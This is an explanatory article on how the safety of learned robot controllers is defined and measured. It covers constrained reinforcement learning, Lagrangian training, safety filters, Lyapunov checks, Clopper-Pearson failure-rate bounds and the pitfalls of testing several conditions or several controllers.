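# Measuring the safety of learned controllers: reproducible tests of the finished model, and their limits

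## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to call one safe?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Control engineers have usually worked out a controller's rules from a model of the machine's physics. A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, and its rules are encoded in numerical weights that a training program adjusts using data or trial and error. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reports that designing a controller from a physics model gives guarantees under known operating conditions, while the data-driven approach gives up formal guarantees in order to adapt well to new settings.

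Learned controllers already run on real machines. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers in simulation and then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and on a small Crazyflie drone, which had to fly between waypoints without collisions. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, expect learned controllers to set antenna tilt, transmission power and beam direction in 6G mobile networks, and note that regulators increasingly want ways to certify such functions.

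### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

A toy problem can illustrate most of the ideas. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must achieve a goal while avoiding dangers. Ji, Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt and extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In the task called Goal, a robot drives to a marked spot, which the simulator moves each time the robot arrives. The simplest robot has two actuators, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation page, the first level with dangers has eight hazards, scattered at random over a square three units wide, and a limit of 1,000 time steps. The hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, but every step it spends inside one counts as unsafe. An episode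 is one complete run, from a random starting layout to the time limit.

At each step the controller receives a list of numbers. Sixteen of them encode how near the goal is in each of sixteen directions, and another sixteen do the same for the hazards. The controller outputs two numbers, one per actuator. Everything else, including the robot's body, the floor, the hazards and the physics, belongs to the environment. The controller and environment form a closed loop because each action changes what the controller observes next. If the robot turns left, a hazard that was ahead appears on its right, and the next command depends on that new reading. An open-loop controller issues its commands without observing their results.

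The loop makes a controller harder to judge than a program that labels photographs. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next, but a robot that steers slightly wide arrives at a slightly different place, receives a different observation there, and may steer wider still. Suppose it strays a tenth of a millimetre from its intended path and every later step enlarges the deviation by one per cent. After 1,000 steps the deviation is about 21,000 times larger, or roughly two metres. If every step instead shrinks the existing deviation by one per cent, the total never exceeds a centimetre, even if each step also adds a new error of a tenth of a millimetre.

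A nearly correct controller can still go wrong in an environment that damps disturbances. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved this for controllers trained to copy an expert's recorded demonstrations. In some environments, every disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both with no control and under the expert's control, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator can end up with an error in use that exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the recordings can fit two different environments, each with its own expert, and the commands that stabilise one destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands did better in the long run than every learned controller they tried. The result does not hold if the demonstrations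 cover a wide enough range of situations, and controllers that commit to several actions at a time can also avoid the problem.

So a low error on individual decisions is weak evidence about a whole run, and safety should be judged over the full episode. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same point about controllers in general: a controller that withstands small disturbances at every step may still violate safety over a long horizon, because errors compound.

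### Reward, cost and budget

Most controllers in this literature come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a training program lets the controller act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the Goal task, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. Hazards do not affect the reward, so a controller trained on it alone will learn to take the shortest route even when that route crosses a hazard, as it often does.

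Ray and colleagues prefer to reward the controller for the task and set a separate limit on harm, rather than subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. They object that nobody can tell beforehand what size of penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. With too small a penalty, the controller learns to accept hazards in exchange for speed, and with too large a one it may learn nothing useful.

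The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The constrained version adds a cost, which is a number recording unsafe events, and a cost budget d, which is the total that the designer will tolerate. In Safety Gym the cost cₜ is by default 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode of T steps is then

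C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ + … (up to step T),

and training looks for the controller π with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

J(π) = E[C] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, the average over all possible episodes, given the random starting layouts and any randomness in the environment or the controller. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot may on average spend 2.5 per cent of its time inside hazards.

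Many training methods use a discounted total, which multiplies the cost at step t by a factor such as 0.99 raised to the power t. With a factor of 0.99, an unsafe step halfway through a 1,000-step episode counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Discounting is convenient for the mathematics of training. But a discounted budget of 25 is a different requirement from a plain count of 25 unsafe steps, so anyone who claims a controller is safe has to specify which they used.

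### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Three meanings of "safe" matter most for judging a finished controller.

- **Safe on average:** the expected cost is within the budget, E[C] ≤ d. This is the constraint above.
- **Safe in nearly every episode:** the probability that an episode goes over the budget is small, P(C > d) ≤ δ, where δ is a share fixed in advance, such as 5 per cent.
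- **Never unsafe:** no violation happens in any episode, P(C > 0) = 0.

Suppose two controllers have a cost budget of 25. Controller A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Controller B has a cost of 0 in 90 per cent of episodes and 200 in the other 10 per cent. Both have an average cost of 20, which is below the budget.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | 20 | 20 |
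| Episodes over the budget of 25 | none | 1 in 10 |
| Episodes with any time in a hazard | all | 1 in 10 |

Both are safe on average. If δ is 5 per cent, only A is safe in nearly every episode. Neither is free of violations, but B does better because it usually avoids hazards, while A enters one in every episode. Which is preferable depends on what the cost stands for. A is preferable if 20 steps on the edge of a wet patch are trivial but 200 steps in it may ruin the motor, and B is preferable if a single step is already a collision.

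A controller can do worse than B with the same average cost. One with a cost of 26 in ten episodes out of thirteen and 0 in the rest also averages 20, but it breaks the budget 77 per cent of the time. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a constraint on expected cost guarantees compliance only on average, so violations can be frequent even when the constraint holds. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) points out that the average also treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

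The optimal controller under an average constraint can behave like B, so the effect is not limited to contrived controllers. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. If the expected damage may not exceed c, the optimal controller goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6, so the chance of going left six or more times in a row, and thus doing more than five units of damage, is (5/6)⁶, or about one in three. If the damage itself may never exceed five units, the optimal controller goes left exactly five times and stops.

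A strict enough limit on the average cost also limits the probability that an episode contains a violation. When each unsafe step costs 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint. An expected cost of 0.01 therefore means that at most one episode in a hundred contains any violation. With a budget of 25, the inequality gives no useful limit, because no probability exceeds 1. Mestres and colleagues state more generally that a suitable choice of cost can make the average constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

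A probability of safety may refer to a single time step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues define probabilistic safety at each time step. If the steps were independent, a robot with a 99.9 per cent probability of avoiding hazards at each step would complete 1,000 steps without a violation only 37 per cent of the time.

The environment may make it impossible for any controller to guarantee that it will never be unsafe. *LUCID* (2025) points out that when random disturbances have no upper limit, safety can generally be stated only as a probability. For example, a gust of wind strong enough to push a drone into a wall may be extremely unlikely, but its probability is not zero under the bell-shaped noise that many models assume.

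A robot that starts outside the hazards and never moves meets all three definitions, because its cost is always zero. GS and colleagues rule this out by counting an episode as failed if the cost goes over budget or the robot does not complete its task. A failure event is a yes-or-no condition of this kind, fixed before testing begins.

### Safe method, safe model, safe system

People apply the word "safe" to three different objects, and evidence about one easily passes for evidence about another.

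A training method may be safe in the sense that the robot does little damage while it is still learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim for this in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method is meant to keep the expected cost within a set limit in every training episode, whereas many others ensure this only at the end of training. Safety during training is separate from the safety of the finished controller, so Ray and colleagues recommend measuring both the final controller's cost and the cost rate over the whole of training. The same method can also produce many different controllers, because training involves random choices. A number called the training seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives different weights and possibly different behaviour.

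The finished model is one particular set of weights. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) ask, "Is this policy safe to deploy?" They treat this as a question to settle after training, with statistical guarantees and three possible answers: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain. GS and colleagues hold that algorithms that train under safety constraints are useful but address a fundamentally different problem from certifying the trained model.

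A whole system is the model together with its machine, in the conditions where it will work. The operating domain is the range of conditions that a safety claim covers. For the toy robot, it might be eight hazards on a flat three-unit square. The next level of the same task has ten hazards and ten fragile vases on a larger square, and it also penalizes hitting the vases, so a result from the easier level does not by itself show that the controller is safe on the harder one. For physical machines, the domain also covers sensor noise, worn or sluggish actuators, the weight of the load, floor friction and the delay between command and movement. The same weights may be safe on a dry floor and unsafe on a wet one, so a safety claim is incomplete unless it states the operating domain.

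The finished model also includes more than the file of weights. The weights have to be frozen, because further learning in use would change the controller. Most controllers also rescale their inputs before the network receives them, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, both recorded during training. GS and colleagues normalised observations in this way while training their test controllers. If an engineer loses those recorded values, or lets them keep updating, the same weights receive different numbers and give different commands. Engineers also often round the weights from 32 bits to 8 to fit a network onto a small onboard computer. This shifts each output a little, and in a closed loop small shifts can grow. Some controllers output a probability distribution over actions, and their behaviour depends on whether the deployed version draws from that distribution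 or always takes its centre. Finally, a separate component called a safety filter may replace an action that would lead to an unsafe state, so a test without the filter does not measure the system the customer will run.

The people who most need to know whether a controller is safe often cannot look inside it. GS and colleagues describe a buyer who receives a controller as a sealed program or a remote service because the vendor wants to protect its intellectual property. The buyer has black-box access, meaning they can send observations and receive actions but cannot see the weights, code or training data. A buyer with a simulator or a test track can still run the controller in closed loop for as many episodes as time and money permit.

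Proponents of measuring safety treat it as a property of a finished model in a stated operating domain. They argue that the evidence for it should be tests of that exact model that other people can repeat, however the vendor trained it. A buyer would then need only a failure event, a domain and enough episodes, without having to trust the vendor's method or know its secrets.

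## Why does training for safety not show that the finished controller is safe?

A common way to train a controller under a cost limit is Lagrangian training, which replaces the limit with a penalty. The training program scores the controller on its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of cost.

With a fixed price, this would be the penalty that Ray and colleagues object to. Lagrangian training instead adjusts the price as it goes. Each round has three steps:

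1. The program runs the current controller for a batch of episodes and records the average cost, Ĉ.
2. It changes the weights in the direction that raises the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. It updates the price: λ becomes λ + η(Ĉ − d), or zero if that number is negative. Here d is the budget and η (eta) is a small step size.

The penalty weight on cost rises when the controller is over budget and falls when it is under. Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and the weight starts at 0.5. A first batch with an average cost of 60 raises the weight by 0.35 to 0.85, a second averaging 40 raises it to 1.00, and a third averaging 20 lowers it to 0.95.

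If the price and the weights both settle, the measured cost cannot be above the budget, because the price would then still be rising. But training may stop before they settle, and the update rule by itself limits only an average over the whole run. Each round changes λ by at least η(Ĉ − d). Adding up N rounds therefore gives

(average of Ĉ over all rounds) − d ≤ λ_N / (ηN),

where λ_N is the final price. If the price ends at 1 after 1,000 rounds with η = 0.01, the average cost over the run is at most 0.1 above the budget. That average covers a thousand successive controllers, and the customer receives only the last one.

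The last controller that training produces can have a cost far from the average over the run. A robot might have two routes to its goal. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a safety cost of 50, and the slow route earns 6 and has no safety cost. The fast route scores better while the penalty per unit of cost is below 0.08, and the slow route scores better above that. The penalty rises each time the robot takes the fast route and falls each time it takes the slow one, so it hovers around 0.08 and the controller keeps switching. The cost averages 25 over the run, which is exactly the budget, but an engineer who stops training at one moment gets a controller whose cost is 50, and one who stops a little later gets a controller whose cost is zero. Real networks change more gradually, and some versions of the method damp the swings by also reacting to how fast the cost is changing.

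Even when a training run settles, it doesn't show that the finished controller is safe. The program measures cost on a limited number of episodes, before the latest change to the weights. The budget usually limits only the average cost per episode, and every episode comes from the training environment, which may differ from the operating domain.

### Measuring controllers after training

The training seed alone can affect how safe the finished controller is. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained a simulated boat to reach random targets among obstacles. The boat received 15 laser distance readings and the direction and distance of its target. Its reward included a penalty for crashing but no cost budget, so the study is evidence about seeds and not about Lagrangian training. The two best training methods produced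 controllers that reached the target more than 95 per cent of the time.

The researchers then took the five most successful controllers from each of the three best seeds and checked them against simple rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close on the left, go straight or turn right". Without running more episodes, they divided the range of possible sensor readings into small boxes and calculated bounds on the network's outputs for each box. The controllers from one seed broke the rule in 9.3 per cent of the relevant range on average, compared with 5.3 per cent for another seed and zero for the third, a difference that success rates alone would not have revealed.

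The percentage is an upper bound on the probability of misbehaviour only if the boat meets all readings in the range equally often, though Marchesini and colleagues describe it as one without that condition. A real boat might spend much of its time in the part of the range where the controller misbehaves, or never enter it. The size of the seed effect depends on the training method, since their other method gave 1.3 per cent with all three seeds.

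Later work compared methods that do have an explicit cost limit. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested six existing methods and their new method, PLS, on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, running each method five times per task. All six existing methods train offline, meaning they learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes without running the controller. Each of the six went over the limit on at least one task.

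| Method | How it handles the limit | Tasks over the limit (of 9) | Worst average cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | Lagrangian price | 8 | 27.0 |
| BEAR-Lag | Lagrangian price | 6 | 12.4 |
| COptiDICE | reweights the recordings | 5 | 6.6 |
| CCAC | learns how behaviour varies with the limit | 5 | 7.6 |
| CDT | takes a target cost as an input | 2 | 2.2 |
| CPQ | treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 1 | 3.1 |
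| PLS | tunes CDT's targets by running it | 0 | 0.9 |

The two Lagrangian methods did worst, but offline training is especially hard for them. The training program cannot measure the controller's cost, so it must estimate it from recordings of other controllers. Once the estimate is within the budget, the penalty on cost stops rising, whatever the true cost is. The results are therefore weaker evidence about Lagrangian training with live episodes. CPQ had a good record, but its reward was about zero or negative on all three tasks with the four-legged Ant robot, so its safety there was much like that of a robot that stays still.

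PLS uses the same kind of network as CDT, with the same settings. The network takes a target reward and a target cost as extra inputs. CDT's users normally set the target cost to the limit and hope that the real cost follows. PLS instead runs the trained controller with cautious targets, records the results, and fits a statistical model that predicts the cost for other targets with a margin of error. It then tries only targets for which the prediction plus the margin is within the limit. On a task where Ant runs in a circle, CDT's average cost was 2.23 times the limit with the usual targets. PLS reduced it to 0.77 times the limit by measuring the finished network and changing those two inputs. Wachi and colleagues prove that the search stays safe with high probability if it starts from a target known to be safe and the statistical model fits, but they acknowledge that a few unsafe runs may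 still occur in practice.

### Safe data and unsafe controllers

Because offline training depends on recordings, one approach is to make sure that the recordings are safe. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) does this with a statistical guarantee. A network learns to score every recorded episode from comparisons that record only which of two short clips is safer. The method then keeps the episodes that score above a threshold and trains a controller to copy them.

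To choose the threshold, the program draws 200 recordings at random and checks whether each episode went over budget. A statistical test uses the results to decide whether at most 25 per cent of the selected episodes are over budget. The probability of certifying a selection that fails this standard is at most 10 per cent. If no threshold passes, the method issues no certificate and uses a smaller, more cautious selection.

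Haroon and Fleming say that the certificate covers the training data and not the controller. They tried the method on fifteen simulated tasks with five seeds each, and the controllers' average cost was within budget on twelve of the tasks. Only four of those twelve had certified data, and the other eight used the uncertified fallback.

The Swimmer task shows how far a controller's safety can differ from that of its training data. Only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were over budget, well within the 25 per cent standard, although the test could not certify this. Controllers trained to copy these episodes had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. For comparison, the researchers trained controllers only on episodes that really were within budget. Those controllers still exceeded the budget on three of the fifteen tasks, with costs of about 37 against a budget of 20, and 33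 and 44 against budgets of 25.

The opposite also happened in another task, CarRun. More than half of the recorded episodes exceeded the cost budget of 10, but a controller that copied all of them had an average cost below 1.

The standard mathematical limit on how far copying errors can compound is too loose to help. If ε measures how much the copy's choices differ on average from the recorded ones, T is the number of steps and each step costs at most 1, the copy's expected cost exceeds that of the recorded behaviour by at most 2T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, this allows an extra cost of 2,000, although a whole episode can cost at most 1,000. To guarantee an extra cost below 20, ε would have to be below 0.00001.

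Asking the controller for less cost does not always help either. CDT learns from recordings in which every step has a cost label, far more information than 200 yes-or-no answers, and its user can set a target cost. Lowering the target lowered the cost on Swimmer, where targets of 5, 10 and 20 produced average costs of 6.9, 11.4 and 21.5. It had almost no effect on PointButton1, where a simple robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards. Targets of 5, 10, 15 and 25 produced average costs of 100.4, 101.0, 104.4 and 101.2, against a budget of 25. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to the recordings, which contain no episodes with the combination of high reward and low cost that CDT was asked to produce. A buyer cannot tell from the target alone whether a task is like Swimmer or like PointButton1.

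Better data often produces better controllers. When the researchers retrained CDT on certified selections from the four certified tasks, all 36 runs were within budget. On one of those tasks, CarGoal1, the average cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8. Across 235 pairs of datasets and controllers, the share of over-budget episodes in the data explained 41 per cent of the variation in the controllers' cost, after allowing for differences between tasks. That is a good reason to clean the data before training, but more than half of the variation remains unexplained.

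In an appendix, Haroon and Fleming report tests of the finished controllers. Once training ends, a controller is a fixed function, so its test episodes are independent and anyone can count how many go over budget. The researchers ran 2,000 new episodes for each of the five seeds on each of the fifteen tasks, 150,000 in all. From these they calculated an upper confidence bound on each controller's average cost, using a method whose bound falls below the true average at most 10 per cent of the time. On ten tasks, the bound was within budget for every seed.

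PointCircle1 counts as one of the twelve successes but was not among the ten. Its average cost over the five seeds was about 21, against a budget of 25. Three seeds averaged between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1. The method passes on this task, yet a customer who receives the worst seed gets a controller with more than twice the permitted cost. That controller's cost was 54 or more in half of its episodes, so it was usually over budget. For the seed that averaged 27.6, the cost was 14 or less in half of the episodes, but a minority of very bad ones pulled up the average.

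The researchers looked for signs that would identify bad seeds without a test. They considered how many episodes the selection contained, what share of the recordings it kept and how many of the selected episodes were over budget. Each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost. They conclude that a seed that misuses good data "can only be caught by running it".

People often train offline because live trials of a controller are dangerous or expensive, and testing the finished controller requires such trials. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend certifying the data first, since this needs no trials and the same data can be used for many controllers, though they regard a certificate on the finished controller as a stronger statement about that controller.

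### Safety by construction

All of this evidence concerns designs whose safety depends on what the network has learned. Some designs instead make unsafe behaviour impossible whatever the network has learned. If they work, a buyer may not need to test the controller.

One such design is the safety filter, which checks each action before the machine carries it out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory, starting with a list of failure states, such as contact with a wall. The filter has to check more than the next step, because a car that has not yet hit the wall may already be too close to stop. The paper therefore defines a safe set, which contains every state from which some choice of actions can avoid failure for ever. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second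 squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is heading straight for the wall, it is in the safe set at 12 metres away but not at 8.

A perfect filter lets a proposed action through unchanged if every possible result is still in the safe set. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that keeps the machine in the set. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, even if the network is untrained or badly trained.

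Oh and colleagues also prove that a controller trained with a perfect filter in place can, in the limit of long training, earn as much reward as the best controller that never fails. Engineers can also reuse the same filter for many tasks, as long as the machine and the set of failures stay the same.

The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists. The researchers had to build approximations for their experiments, which used two simulated driving tasks with five seeds each. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them, because some of the network's estimates were wrong. The other filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came safely to a stop. There were no violations with this filter.

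The second filter needs a simulation that matches the world and a state that is known to be safe, which for this car is standing still. The match can be exact in a benchmark, where the world is itself a simulation, but it will not be exact on a real floor. Suppose the floor is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, while the filter still assumes 5. The filter lets the car approach to within 10 metres of the wall at 10 metres per second, then brakes as hard as it can. The car now needs 20 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 7 metres per second, even though the filter has followed its rules correctly. Other filters use barrier functions, which slow a machine down as it nears the edge of a safe set, and these also require a model of how the machine will respond.

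A filter also makes it harder to judge whether the controller itself is safe. During training, the filter turns every dangerous command into a harmless one, so training does little to stop the controller from issuing dangerous commands. A customer who removes the filter has no evidence of how safe the controller is without it.

A second kind of design restricts what the network can choose. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) apply this to a small four-rotor drone that has to fly to a point and hover. Their network picks from a short list of conventional control laws instead of commanding the rotors directly. The laws differ in how strongly they correct errors in position, speed and so on. For each law, the researchers prove that an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, falls whenever the drone's error is large, so the error cannot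 grow beyond a certain size. The researchers argue that because every law on the list is safe, the network can choose them in any order, even while it is still learning.

The proof has a gap at this last step. It treats each control law separately, with its own Lyapunov function, so the region in which one law keeps the drone has a different shape from the region for another. A drone that switches laws may be inside the first region but outside the second, and switching between two stable laws can produce an unstable system. A single Lyapunov function that works for every law on the list would close the gap. The proof also assumes exact equations for the drone's flight and a planned path without abrupt changes, and it doesn't account for wind or the limits of the motors.

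Both designs are improvements, since a filter or a short list of control laws is easier to examine than a large network. But their guarantees come from a model of the machine and its surroundings, not from training. Relying on such a guarantee requires measuring how well the real machine brakes, how long its commands take to arrive and how strong the wind gets in the operating domain. It also requires running the assembled system, in case the model omits something.

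### Checking the controller after training

In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) separate training from evidence. They work with implicit networks, which find their internal values by solving an equation instead of passing data through one layer after another. Ordinary layered networks are a special case. The researchers use training in simulation only to propose a candidate, then freeze the weights and run a separate mathematical check.

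The check is a search for a Lyapunov function V that shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, from any state. If V falls by 19 per cent per step, less than 2 per cent of it is left after 20 steps, so the system must be settling down. A computer can search for such a function efficiently once the weights are fixed. If it finds one, the guarantee holds however training produced the weights. If it does not, the researchers retrain with a penalty for failing the check, or change the design, and try again. They accept a controller only after a successful check, and treat results without one only as "simulation evidence".

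This check is a calculation and involves no test episodes. In its basic form, it covers every starting state at once, but only for a machine with known, linear equations and no hard limit on its motors. With such a limit, the guarantee can hold only within a region. In one of the paper's examples, an unstable system's error grows by half at every step and its motor can subtract at most 1, so no controller can bring the error back once it exceeds 2. A robot that steers among randomly scattered hazards does not have such simple equations, so deciding whether to accept its controller after training usually requires running it and counting the failures.

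## How is a finished controller's failure rate measured?

To measure a failure rate, a tester treats each episode as one trial with two possible outcomes, failure or success. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the controller, together with its input scaling and any safety filter.
2. Fix the failure event.
3. Fix the distribution of starting states and disturbances, from which the simulator draws each episode at random.
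4. Choose the number of episodes N, the highest acceptable failure rate p\*, and an error rate δ for the test itself.
5. Run N independent episodes and count the failures, k.
6. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true failure rate, and issue a certificate only if the bound is no higher than p\*.

In step 4, the threshold p\* limits how often the controller may fail, while δ limits how often the method may produce a bound that is too low. GS and colleagues set p\* at 5 per cent and δ at 10 per cent, which gives a confidence level of 90 per cent.

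The failure rate depends on the distribution in step 3, so that distribution is part of the result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot arm's performance as an average over a distribution of environments, which might differ in their objects, lighting, table texture and the positions of everything on the table. Suppose a controller fails in half of all crowded layouts and never in open ones. Its failure rate is 1 per cent if 2 per cent of layouts are crowded, and 10 per cent if 20 per cent are.

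The episodes must also be independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode and fully reset the simulator between episodes. The steps within an episode depend on each other, so an episode of 1,000 steps is still only one trial. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that on real robots, a shared set-up, a shared operator or continuous running can make trials correlated. Repeating a trial does not always add evidence. If a tester runs ten layouts ten times each, and neither the controller nor the simulator has any randomness, the hundred episodes give only ten independent results. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 90 per cent confidence is then 20.6 per cent, not the 2.3 per cent that a hundred independent episodes would give.

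### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The observed rate k/N is not a safe ceiling, because an unsafe controller can be lucky. The method that GS and colleagues use, the Clopper-Pearson bound, allows for luck exactly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing at most k failures in N independent episodes is

P(at most k failures) = Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N episodes fail. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which it equals δ. Any higher failure rate would make a result this good less likely than δ. Statistical software finds the value directly, as the point below which a share 1 − δ of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k lies.

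The bound is lower than the true failure rate only when the tester sees so few failures that, at the true rate, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is below δ. All such counts together have a probability below δ, so the bound is too low with probability at most δ, for any true rate and any N, however small.

With no failures, only the term for j = 0 remains, and the equation becomes

(1 − p)ᴺ = δ, so the upper bound is 1 − δ^(1/N).

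To certify a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, a tester needs N trials without a failure, where 0.95ᴺ is at most 0.1. The smallest such N is 45, which gives an upper bound of 4.99 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound after N clean trials is roughly 3/N. *Physical AI* gives 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. The number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to the target rate, so certifying a rate of one in a million would take millions of clean trials.

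A common shortcut replaces the exact calculation with a bell curve. It puts the upper bound at

k/N + z √[(k/N)(1 − k/N)/N],

where z is 1.28 for 90 per cent confidence. With no failures, the square root is zero and so is the bound, even after a single episode. With one failure in 77 episodes, the shortcut gives 3.0 per cent, while the exact bound is 4.96 per cent. Consider a controller that fails in 1 per cent of episodes. In a test of 100 episodes it has a 37 per cent chance of no failures, and each time that happens the shortcut gives a bound of zero. The shortcut is therefore wrong 37 per cent of the time instead of 10. The bell curve is a good approximation when a test produces many failures and many successes, but a safe controller should produce few failures.

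Another approximation, the Wilson interval, does not collapse in this way. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses it for an automated system that generates and trains robot controllers, with ten attempts at each task. Ten successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent interval of 72 to 100 per cent, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 28 per cent. The corresponding Clopper-Pearson limit is 31 per cent. The Wilson interval is usually a little tighter, but it can miss the true rate more often than its stated error rate. *Physical AI* also describes a randomised bound, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This bound is slightly tighter, but two testers with identical data can get different results, which is a drawback in a test meant to be reproducible.

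### How many episodes are enough?

GS and colleagues calculate the minimum number of trials needed to certify a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, for different numbers of observed failures.

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
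| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The number of episodes required grows quickly as the observed rate approaches the 5 per cent threshold. Random variation in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so a test needs about four times as many episodes to resolve a gap half as large. With 20 failures in 538 episodes, the gap to the threshold is 1.3 percentage points, and with 100 failures in 2,275 episodes, it is 0.6. No finite number of episodes can reliably certify a controller whose true rate is exactly at the threshold.

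A short test is as strict as a long one with unsafe controllers, but it rejects many more safe ones. The next table shows how often a controller would pass each of three such tests.

| True failure rate | 45 episodes, no failures allowed | 306 episodes, up to 10 allowed | 2,275 episodes, up to 100 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 40% | 95% | over 99% |
| 4% | 16% | 32% | 85% |
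| 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A vendor whose controller fails in 1 per cent of episodes would be unwise to accept the 45-episode test, which rejects such a controller more than a third of the time. A buyer who cares only about keeping out bad controllers has less reason to pay for the longer tests.

### Testing several conditions or several controllers

Each upper bound on the failure rate has some chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of bounds. Suppose a tester measures one controller under nine levels of sensor and motor noise, and each bound has up to a 10 per cent chance of being too low. If the nine tests are independent, the probability that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 61 per cent.

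The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. The probability of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual error probabilities, so nine tests at 10/9 (about 1.1) per cent each keep the overall probability within 10 per cent. The correction raises the minimum number of failure-free episodes from 45 to 88 per condition. In large samples it raises the bound only slightly. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per condition, and for a controller that failed in 2.87 per cent of them, the correction raised the bound from about 3.1 to 3.28 per cent.

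Whether a tester needs the correction depends on the claim. GS and colleagues need it because they map the conditions under which a controller passes, and a single undeserved pass makes the map wrong. If a buyer will accept the controller only when it passes all nine tests, that decision requires no correction. A controller that is unsafe in one condition would still have to pass the test for that condition, and its chance of doing so is at most 10 per cent.

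For their training-data certificates, Haroon and Fleming fix the order of their candidate thresholds in advance, test each at the full error rate, and stop at the first one that does not pass. This procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes, which happens at most 10 per cent of the time. On the PointGoal1 task, it issued a certificate in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for Bonferroni over the same twelve thresholds. A controller's tester could test noise levels the same way, starting from the mildest.

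Selecting among controllers raises the same problem, and vendors can easily produce many by changing the training seed. If twenty controllers each fail in 5 per cent of episodes, the chance that at least one passes a 45-episode test without a failure is 88 per cent. A vendor who submits only that test result is presenting a lucky result as evidence of safety. Vendors can avoid this by correcting for having tested all twenty, or by choosing a controller on one set of episodes and testing it on a new set.

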